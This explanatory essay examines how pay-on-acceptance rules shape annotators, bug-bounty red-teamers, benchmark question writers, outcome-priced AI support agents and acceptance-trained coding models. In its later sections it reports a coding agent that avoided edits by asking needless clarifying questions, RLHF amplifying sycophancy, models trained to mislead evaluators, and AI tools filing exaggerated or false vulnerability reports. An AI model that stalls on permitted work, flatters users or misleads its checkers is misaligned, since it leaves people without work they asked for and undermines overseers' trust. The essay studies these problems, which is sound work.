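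Flagging costs an annotator more if a rejection also puts her future work at risk. Suppose each rejection carries a 2 per cent risk that she loses her account, which would have earned her another $500. Each rejection then costs her a further $10 on average. Flagging makes a rejection 40 percentage points more likely, so this risk adds $4 to the expected cost of flagging, raising it from $6 to $10.

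The cost of flagging also depends on when she notices the flaw. The $6 figure assumes she has already done the whole hour's work. If she notices after 40 minutes and can start another task straight away, the remaining 20 minutes are worth $4.50, so flagging costs only $1.50, leaving aside any risk to her account. If she notices in the first five minutes, she earns more by flagging and moving on than by finishing. A platform that pays in full for quick reports therefore risks receiving a lot of them, which may be why some pay nothing for a skip or limit the number of tasks a worker can skip.

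In the LiDAR project described earlier, an annotator who spent five minutes on the initial check and then cancelled without pay would lose about $1 at these rates. If she found the flaw after 40 minutes, she would lose $9 by cancelling.

All these sums assume that the annotator has another task to move on to. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that they feared the "empty queue", and some stayed up all night to catch new tasks. If an annotator has no other work, the time she saves by flagging earns her nothing, and she again loses at least $6.

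### Checks that reward the expected answer

The simplest quality check asks several people to label the same item and keeps the majority's answer. This works well when most annotators would get the item right, but badly when the problem is hard to spot. Suppose three annotators each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in an item. The chance that at least one notices is about 66 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only 22 per cent. In 44 per cent of cases, exactly one annotator notices the flaw and the other two outvote her.

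If her pay or quality score depends on agreement, she does better by predicting what the other two will say. Even when she is certain of the flaw, there is a 49 per cent chance that neither of them has seen it. Economists have designed payment rules that can reward an honest minority answer, but simply rewarding agreement does not.

Vendors also use hidden test questions, often called golden questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that can inspect only a sample of an annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. They conclude that a good golden question looks like the ordinary questions around it and has a highly certain answer. In their experiments with human preference data, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better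 than the usual attention checks in surveys.

Test questions need certain answers, and the annotator must not be able to tell them from the other items. Both requirements make sense, but together they limit what the method can do. Because disputed items have no agreed answer, test questions can show whether she is paying attention but not whether she handles disputed items honestly. And since any item could be a test, she has reason to answer every one as though the client already had an answer in mind. That answer will match her honest one on easy items, but the two may differ on garbled or contested items, where the safer choice is to guess what the client wants.

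In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a Venezuelan worker describes a task that asked him to label hateful posts. The examples in the instructions were simpler than the posts he had to judge. He said the requester would not count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark his work as wrong if he did. Another worker said buggy tasks could mark her as mistaken even when her answers were correct. Workers warned each other about such tasks, which protected their scores but did not get the bugs fixed.

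Annotation forms can also discourage workers from expressing doubt in other ways. One facial recognition task let workers label a person's race as "Ambiguous", but only if they could not identify it. In other tasks, a category such as "Other" covered both broken items and items that fitted none of the labels. A developer who sees a hundred "Other" labels cannot tell whether the images were faulty or the instructions had a gap.

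### Deferring to the client

Interview studies suggest that many annotators stop thinking of the client's instructions as open to question. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), researchers asked people at annotation companies what quality meant. Their wording varied, but they largely agreed that quality means doing what the client expects. Annotators generally took their doubts to a superior and hardly ever challenged the labels.

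Deferring to the client's instructions is often sensible. A client building a self-driving car is entitled to decide whether an ambulance needs its own label, and an annotator who made her own rules would spoil the data. Deference becomes a problem when the instructions are wrong, or when the client needs to know that competent people disagree.

Pay only partly explains why annotators defer to clients. *The Data-Production Dispositif* found strong deference among salaried workers at the Argentine outsourcing firm, who would not have lost a task fee by raising a doubt. Most of those asked what they would do if unsure about the instructions said they would follow the client's opinion, because the client knew what the system was for. Their managers encouraged them to think about what the client might want and passed on few of their concerns.

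Instructions can also suppress doubt among people who earn an hourly wage. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), about 100 annotators earned $15 an hour to judge actions in moral scenarios, many of which were deliberately ambiguous. They could answer "Unsure", but the instructions asked them to "choose definitive answers as much as possible". A dataset full of "Unsure" would have been little use to the researchers, but their request makes it harder to know how confident the annotators were.

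The Venezuelan platform workers had more to fear. They typically earned about $20 a week, and the platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12. A worker banned before reaching the minimum lost the whole balance, which could be more than half a week's income. One interviewee said that a platform would expel people who had followed the instructions thoroughly if the result was not what the client wanted. Another had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no income besides the platform work.

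The Venezuelan and Argentine workers differed in country, employer and type of task as well as in pay, so comparing them cannot show that pay caused the difference. The researchers found the Venezuelans through online groups, so they may not be typical of platform workers. Interviews like these can explain why someone obeys an instruction she thinks is wrong, but they do not measure how many flaws annotators noticed and did not report, or how many more they would have reported under a different contract.

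### The case for rejecting work

Besides keeping out bad work, the threat of rejection may make honest workers take more care. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* by asking 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article with 20 deliberate spelling mistakes.

The researchers offered every worker a base fee of 50 cents. They told a random half of the workers that they would receive it if they found at least one mistake. The first mistake came within the opening lines, so the fee was practically guaranteed. They told the other half nothing, so those workers faced the usual risk of rejection. Within each half, some workers had no bonus, some received an extra $1 whatever they did, and some could earn an extra $1 by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers had found.

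When there was no bonus, guaranteeing payment led workers to find 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers normally assume a poor submission may go unpaid, and work harder because of it. The bonus for accuracy led workers without the guarantee to find 1.3 more mistakes. Paying everyone the extra dollar had the same effect, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

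The guarantee may have affected workers' effort both by removing the fear of rejection and by stating that finding one mistake was enough. In a follow-up experiment, some workers could earn the bonus by finding five mistakes, and others by finding 25 per cent of the mistakes that other workers had found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were almost the same, but workers given the target of five found 1.9 fewer mistakes. Stating a low number seems to reduce effort by itself, so the threat of rejection probably produced less work than the first experiment suggests.

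Ho and colleagues also tried bonuses on three other tasks. The bonuses helped only where people who spent longer on the task tended to do it better.

| Task | What a worker had to do for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Find 75% of the mistakes others found | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes |
| Comparing pairs of pictures | Judge 80% of pairs correctly | More pairs judged correctly | Yes |
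| Transcribing handwriting | Transcribe 90% of the words in one passage | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | Transcribe 80%, 85% or 90% of the words | No clear effect | No |

Workers without a bonus transcribed about 95 per cent of the handwriting correctly, which left little room to improve. They transcribed only about 75 per cent of the speech recordings correctly, which left more room, but many may have been unable to make out the words. The size of the bonus also mattered, and in the proofreading task five cents made little or no difference.

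This suggests that performance pay is useful in AI evaluation when a judgement depends on care, such as checking every citation in a chatbot's answer. It is less likely to help when an annotator lacks the knowledge to judge the answer, and the threat of rejection may then only encourage a confident guess.

The proofreading result does not contradict the idea that making pay depend on acceptance reduces flagging. Workers who risked rejection reported more faults, but finding faults was the job the client had ordered, as it is in contests that offer prizes for questions that defeat AI models. The workers had no reason to think that a long list of mistakes would annoy anyone. The experiment did not test whether they would have reported a fault in the task itself, such as an article with half its text missing.

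No one appears to have measured how acceptance-contingent pay affects that kind of report in data annotation. A researcher could do so by planting flawed tasks among sound ones, randomly assigning workers to hourly pay or pay per accepted task, and counting how many flaws each group reported and how many sound tasks it wrongly reported as flawed. The $6 loss in the earlier example shows the direction of the incentive, but not how many annotators act on it.

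### What vendors tell their clients

Payment on acceptance can discourage a vendor from paying annotators who report faulty tasks. Suppose a vendor sells comparisons to a developer for $20 each, payable on acceptance, and pays its annotators $15. If it pays an annotator for reporting a garbled prompt but the developer won't pay for the item, the vendor loses $15. It can avoid the loss by refusing to pay for such reports, which passes the developer's terms on to the annotator. If it also pays its reviewers by the number of items they clear, a reviewer who spends ten minutes investigating a doubtful item gives up the fees for several quick approvals.

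It is unclear how many contracts work like this, because the industry is secretive. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta would not disclose in 2025 which annotation services they used. A developer could instead pay for its vendor's time, and some clients work closely enough with a vendor to hear about problems early. The Argentine firm wrote instructions with its largest client, and its managers could answer annotators' questions.

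That firm also sent its clients monthly reports that included the problems it had encountered. Some clients used the reports, while others insisted on receiving them but never looked at them. The firm kept detailed records of changes to the instructions, partly to protect itself. If a client was dissatisfied, the firm could use the records to prove that it had produced the data as instructed, even if the instructions had been wrong.

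*Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021) recommends building a channel into the annotation software where annotators can ask questions and the client replies, and paying annotators for the time they spend on feedback. It also recommends testing the instructions on a small group before starting the full job, when flaws are still easy to fix.

Checks can also fail to stop payment for work that should have been rejected, as Scale's work for Google shows. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a Scale programme that was meant to employ experts to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said many of these spammers still got paid because there were too few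 people to catch them. Some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

A spammer can make money even with a low acceptance rate. Someone who takes two minutes to fill a $15 task with nonsense, and gets paid for 30 per cent of such tasks, earns $135 an hour for as long as the account stays open, compared with $13.50 for the careful annotator in the earlier example. When checking is this weak, pay per accepted task can reward a spammer more than an honest worker who stops to report a problem.

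Scale disputed the Inc. story and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Meta, another large client, announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* relays a TechCrunch report that Meta later judged Scale's data to be below standard and turned to Scale's competitors, Mercor and Surge. Because Meta had a large financial interest in Scale's success, the reported switch is stronger evidence of poor data than an ordinary customer's complaint. Neither episode shows that payment per accepted item caused the bad data, since weak vetting and rapid growth could have produced it under any contract.

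The documents show that people inside Scale knew about the spam while the programme was running. Landymore does not say whether Scale told Google. Even if Scale removed every bad item it found, Google would have had good reason to want to know how many there were, because a large number would have made the remaining items less trustworthy.

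## Red-teamers paid per accepted finding

A red-teamer working for a bounty earns nothing until she reports a fault, whereas an annotator may lose her fee for reporting one in her task. The red-teamer might test whether a stranger's text can make an AI agent leak its user's data, or she might look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden topics.

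Some red-teamers work on a retainer, a regular fee for being available whenever the developer needs them. Others have hourly contracts and earn the same whether or not they find anything. Under a bug bounty, a developer invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays only for the reports it accepts.

Software companies have long offered bounties, but AI developers started later. In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) has since raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000.

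### When it pays to submit a report

Suppose a bounty hunter thinks the developer will accept her finding with probability a. The reward is R, and writing the report costs her c in time and effort. She gains by submitting it whenever

a > c / R

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, used to pay about $500 for a report of a minor security flaw, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*. A researcher who spends $100 worth of time on a report needs a 20 per cent chance of acceptance to break even, but only a 0.2 per cent chance if an AI model can write it for $1. Whoever receives the report still has to check it.

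A penalty for rejected reports would make her more selective. If each rejection cost her $50, even the $1 report would need about a 9 per cent chance of acceptance to be worth submitting. But penalties are hard to enforce against people who can open new accounts.

Bounties also encourage exaggeration. The curl project paid about $2,500 for a medium-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one, and a reporter loses nothing by writing "critical" at the top of a report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, said in a talk reported by the Linux news site LWN that every report carries that label because people hope for a large reward. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

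### The developer decides what counts

A developer limits what it will pay for by setting the bounty's scope. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's AI bounty of October 2025 offers up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and alignment issues. Google still encourages people to report these problems but doesn't pay for the reports. Anthropic's public bounty terms, posted in May 2026, cover its infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email.

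Both companies have reason to set that limit. Anyone can produce an objectionable chatbot answer in minutes, and a developer that paid for each one would soon run out of money or staff. Some developers instead pay for jailbreaks through narrower programmes. Anthropic, for example, offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

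OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating results they can't reproduce. But it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would succeed about 10,000 times if tried on 100,000 users. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester may therefore earn nothing for finding a harmful flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

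Developers can also refuse to pay for duplicates. Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw that it can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. Without such rules, testers could copy one another or split one discovery into several reports. But a tester cannot see what the developer already knows. In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic warned that it was reworking a permission check in its coding agent, Claude Code, and would probably close new reports about that check as duplicates if the rework would fix the flaws they described.

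The parties may also disagree about severity. In June 2026 the US government warned Anthropic of a jailbreak in its new model, Claude Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. The government then ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a related model worldwide. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was not serious and pointed out that no tester had found a universal one.

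After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed scale. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but a tester can show that a safeguard failed and still get the lowest rating. Anthropic drafted the scale to help developers and governments discuss risks, not to set rewards, but a bounty that used it would limit what testers could earn for such findings.

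Confidentiality terms make these decisions hard to check. Anthropic's public bounty asks testers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Only the first tester to get past all five test questions with a single prompt could claim the $25,000, and OpenAI had discretion over smaller awards for partial success. Secrecy makes sense when a finding could help someone build a weapon, but it also stops testers from showing a rejected report to other experts and asking whether the developer judged it fairly. The curl maintainers, by contrast, aim to publish rejected reports as well as accepted ones.

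Developers can also use their discretion generously. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest with 339 participants and two prizes totaling $30,000. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, including one team that had only a "borderline-universal" jailbreak. A developer that wants good testers to come back has reason to avoid a reputation for refusing to pay.

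### Where testers spend their time

Suppose a tester can choose between two projects that each pay $5,000 if the finding is accepted. She could spend 20 hours on an attack against an AI agent, with a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, and earn $150 an hour on average. Or she could spend 100 hours documenting how a chatbot encourages lonely users' delusions. The harm builds over weeks, no single answer is clearly wrong, and the developer might say the users were already unwell. If she puts the chance of acceptance at 5 per cent, she would expect to earn $2.50 an hour on average.

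The numbers are invented, but the scope rules also push real testers towards failures they can demonstrate quickly and the developer can fix. How strongly testers respond is unknown, and some care more about publication or public credit than about money. Still, a long list of accepted findings is poor evidence that anyone has looked for slow or disputed harms.

### Too many reports

Stenberg describes curl's bug bounty in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts. Between 2019 and January 2026, it paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. That is about $1,200 each, a modest price for finding security flaws in software with perhaps 30 billion installations. But in 2025 the maintainers received a flood of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that did not exist. They had to read more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from six or seven in earlier years.

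They tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty, according to LWN. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because reporters opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg also rejected an entry fee because international payments would be a burden and the fee might keep out people with genuine findings.

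The maintainers stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting to another website, and the number of reports fell sharply. In March they returned to their old platform, still without rewards, and were soon getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. But Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the quality had recovered.

| Reports to curl | Reward offered | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
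|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About 15–16% |
| 45 findings from one AI scanner, November 2026 | No | 11% |

The recovery may not be due to the end of the bounty, because AI models were also getting much better at finding real flaws. Money alone can't explain the flood of reports in 2025 either. HackerOne, which hosted the programme, told the maintainers that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports. Stenberg suspects that the reward was a large part of the problem but considers the exact cause unsettled.

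The last row of the table shows that exaggeration can persist without a bounty. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic scanned curl's code with an AI tool and reported 45 "security vulnerabilities". The maintainers agreed that five (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and said three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11 per cent isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

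But ignoring such reports would be dangerous. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same tool had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which in rare conditions could let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine. Yet the volume of reports had already led the maintainers to stop accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Too many reports can therefore have the same result as too few, because nobody may be available to read a serious one.

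Larger organisations have also restricted their bounties. On 1 October 2026, Google announced that its open-source bounty would stop taking reports of product vulnerabilities until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google had already complained in March about reports of invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Since June, Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments (heise online, *Due to AI*).

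Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026. The company now wants short reports with concrete proof that the bug exists. This adds much more work to a false report than to a true one, since someone with a real bug can usually demonstrate it.

Better proof does not help when there are too many valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund had spent 80 per cent of its money on discoveries and 20 per cent on repairs. Node.js, a volunteer-run project that had relied on the fund,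 then stopped offering rewards but still accepts reports.

### Paying for questions that AI models fail

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI used a similar scheme to build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize fund that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got into the benchmark could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers tried each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly.

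This filter selects hard questions, but it also selects questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong official answers. The models will "fail" nearly all of those 40, because a correct response doesn't match the official one. If they also fail one in eight of the 960 sound questions, 120 of those get through. About a quarter of the questions that reach the reviewers then have wrong official answers, up from 4 per cent of those submitted, even though nobody has cheated.

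The reviewers could have removed these questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be neither a gas nor especially inert.

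FutureHouse used both AI and human experts in its review. Phan and colleagues then checked a similar group of questions themselves and put the error rate at 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if they counted every question that even one expert disputed. If 18 per cent is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82 per cent.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group of writers paid differently, and hurried review of very difficult material could produce many errors under any pay scheme. Either way, paying reviewers to confirm each answer before accepting the question would remove much of the advantage of submitting a wrong answer. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions that it has checked.

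### Red-team firms on contract

A contractor paid a flat fee has no need to pad her report, and she can spend weeks on a diffuse problem that no bounty would cover. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said that the company recruited outside red-teamers through a network and also used specialist assessors for particular subjects. In such arrangements, the developer usually decides whom to invite back.

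Suppose a red-team firm finds a serious flaw just before a model's release, and future contracts with the developer are worth $300,000. If reporting the flaw prominently would cut the chance of renewal from 80 to 60 per cent, the firm would lose $60,000 on average by doing so. A bounty hunter who reported the same flaw might earn $25,000. The firm's incentive reverses if the developer mainly wants to fix flaws, because finding serious ones then makes the firm worth rehiring. Its incentive therefore depends largely on whether the people who renew the contract are responsible for safety or for the release date.

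Little public evidence shows which kind of client is more common. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had governments, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. That is a substantial effort, but we can't tell from the number of hours what the private testers stood to gain or lose by succeeding.

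A failed attack is more reassuring if the attacker badly wanted to succeed. By that standard, a large bounty that nobody claims is better evidence of safety than a contractor's clean report, but only if outsiders know how many people tried. Bounty hunters who find nothing usually leave no record. Anthropic's jailbreak contest was more informative than most because HackerOne published the number of participants and reported more than 300,000 chat interactions.

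## AI products paid for or trained by user acceptance

Many businesses pay for an AI customer-service agent by the month or by the conversation. Under outcome pricing, a business pays only for the requests the agent resolves. The seller's income then depends on acceptance, as a bounty hunter's does. But members of the public do the accepting, and they seldom know that their reply or silence determines whether the seller is paid.

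OpenAI has offered some large clients the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, is also moving towards this kind of pricing. In *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*, Tutova (2026) thinks the move could change how the software industry charges. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that 23 per cent of companies in a 2026 survey of AI product builders used outcome pricing, up from 18 per cent six months earlier.

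### What counts as a resolution

Intercom charges businesses 99 cents for each request that its agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and assumed when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Typing "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, 24 hours of silence after its last answer counts as an assumed resolution, according to Intercom's *Fin pricing*.

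Intercom charges a business 99 cents even when a customer gives up on Fin in frustration and closes the window. It discloses this and advises businesses to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a person. It charges nothing when Fin hands over a conversation because the customer asked for a human or seemed frustrated. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but the rule has no provision for customers who phone the business instead.

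Other descriptions make the terms sound stricter. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that a business pays "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked. But under Intercom's own rules, the business also pays when the customer doesn't reply.

Suppose Fin handles 10,000 conversations for a shop in a month. After getting an answer, 2,000 customers say thanks and 4,000 leave without replying. Of those 4,000, 3,000 have what they needed and 1,000 have given up. Another 3,000 customers ask for a person. The last 1,000 leave when Fin asks them a clarifying question, and Intercom doesn't bill for those conversations.

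| What the shop pays 99 cents for | Billable conversations | Month's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms the answer | 2,000 | $1,980 |
| Customer confirms or leaves silently (Intercom's rule) | 6,000 | $5,940 |
| Customer really got help | 5,000 | $4,950 |
| Any conversation | 10,000 | $9,900 |

Intercom's rule triples the bill compared with charging only for confirmed answers, but charging only for those would leave Intercom unpaid for helping 3,000 other people. Under Intercom's rule, $990 of the bill is for customers who gave up. The shop can't identify those charges from its records, because satisfied customers and those who gave up can both leave without replying. It would have to contact a sample of the customers who didn't reply and ask whether their questions were resolved.

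Under these rules, Intercom can also earn more when Fin guesses what a customer means than when it asks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer's message is ambiguous. If Fin guesses, 60 per cent of such customers say thanks or leave, but the guess has helped only 35 per cent. If Fin asks what they mean, 30 per cent drop out and it helps 56 per cent. Guessing earns Intercom an average of 59 cents per customer and asking earns 55, even though asking helps far more people. This incentive is not evidence that Intercom has tuned Fin to guess.

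Handing a conversation over is the nearest thing Fin has to a flag, and Intercom has weakened a similar incentive against doing so. It now bills for "outcomes", which include handoffs that the business has written into Fin's procedures, so a planned handoff earns the same 99 cents as an answer. Intercom still earns nothing when Fin passes a customer on because it can't answer.

Fin also judges sales prospects. Intercom charges $9.99 for a prospect who meets the business's criteria and 99 cents for one who doesn't, so it earns ten times as much from a pass. But Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* stresses that the business decides what "qualified" means. A wrong pass is also much harder to miss than a wrong answer in a support chat, because a salesperson who calls a hopeless prospect will soon notice.

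### Who bears the cost of failure

A good argument for outcome pricing is that it moves the risk of visible failure from the business to the vendor, whereas pay per use pays the vendor as much for a failure as for a success. If Intercom charged the shop 59.4 cents for every conversation, it would earn the same $5,940 as in the example. Now suppose a bad update leads another 1,000 customers to ask for a person. Intercom's income would stay the same under pay per conversation but fall by $990 under outcome pricing.

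When Intercom set its price at 99 cents per resolution, it expected each one to cost it $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said the company "actually took a hit on each resolution at the start", though Fin later became profitable.

The business can also protect itself by reading what Fin wrote in every conversation that Intercom billed, and by changing vendors if it dislikes what it finds. It usually has reason to do so, because customers who get bad answers complain or shop elsewhere. This safeguard is weaker when the business gains from the customer's loss, as when someone who is owed a refund gives up asking for it.

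Zendesk announced in November 2026 that clients would pay for eligible resolved issues and that it would evaluate each outcome "for quality and completeness". This check could catch a bad answer that the customer had accepted. But Zendesk would be judging work it gets paid for, and each failure it found would reduce what it could charge.

Customers can't ask for more help with an error they don't notice. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she can change her ticket free of charge. She thanks it, which counts as a confirmed resolution, and learns the truth at the airport. If 5 per cent of the 6,000 billed answers in the earlier example contained such errors, Fin would have misled 300 people and Intercom would have earned $297 from them. If Fin had instead admitted its doubt and passed them to a human, Intercom would have earned nothing from them. Outcome pricing therefore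 gives the vendor a strong reason to fix the failures that customers notice, but only a weak reason to fix the rest.

### Acceptance as a training signal

Coding assistants suggest the next few lines of code, and programmers press a key to accept them. Companies use the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers keep, to measure how good the product is. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model raised the acceptance rate of the company's Copilot assistant by 12 per cent and the number of "accepted and retained characters" by 20 per cent. The second measure is stricter because it excludes code that programmers accept and then delete, but neither measure accounts for bugs that programmers never notice.

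The code editor Cursor uses acceptance to train its model as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a training program assigns each output a number called a reward and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A reward affects behaviour much as pay does, but the model doesn't receive it and doesn't have to want it for the training to work.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Cursor's reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores on average

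0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to stay silent whenever p is below 25 per cent. The penalty for rejection makes silence worthwhile. Without it, the model would gain by suggesting something at every keystroke.

Cursor's new model, trained with this method, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. But the score depends on whether the programmer accepts the code, so a bug that she accepts scores the same 0.75 as correct code.

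A reward can also make an AI too cautious. Cursor found that its coding agent, Composer, had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The share of requests that led to edits began to fall. Cursor's staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Intercom's pricing has the opposite bias, because it charges for answers but not for clarifying questions.

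### Why training on approval can increase agreement

Chatbot developers rely on the choices that annotators and users make between pairs of answers, because users don't press a key to accept a chatbot's answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers worry that this encourages sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

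In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human feedback should make a chatbot more sycophantic. In their idealised model, training reweights the answers the chatbot already gives. It multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

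Suppose that when users state a false belief, a chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects them. If agreeing earns half a point more reward than correcting, and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, so the chatbot then agrees 54 per cent of the time. A chatbot that agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time afterwards. If correcting earned the higher reward, training would make agreement rarer.

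Whether training on feedback makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on what the people giving the feedback prefer. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the reward often favoured agreement, and gaps in reward shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

### An early experiment and its flaws

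A model can win approval for a wrong answer by agreeing with the user or by arguing persuasively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested persuasive argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of that period. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained the first model with two different rewards, one based on votes on Chatbot Arena, the public ranking site, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, to imitate what human checkers tend to do.

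The researchers then hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 for those judging answers), so their pay gave them no reason to approve bad work.

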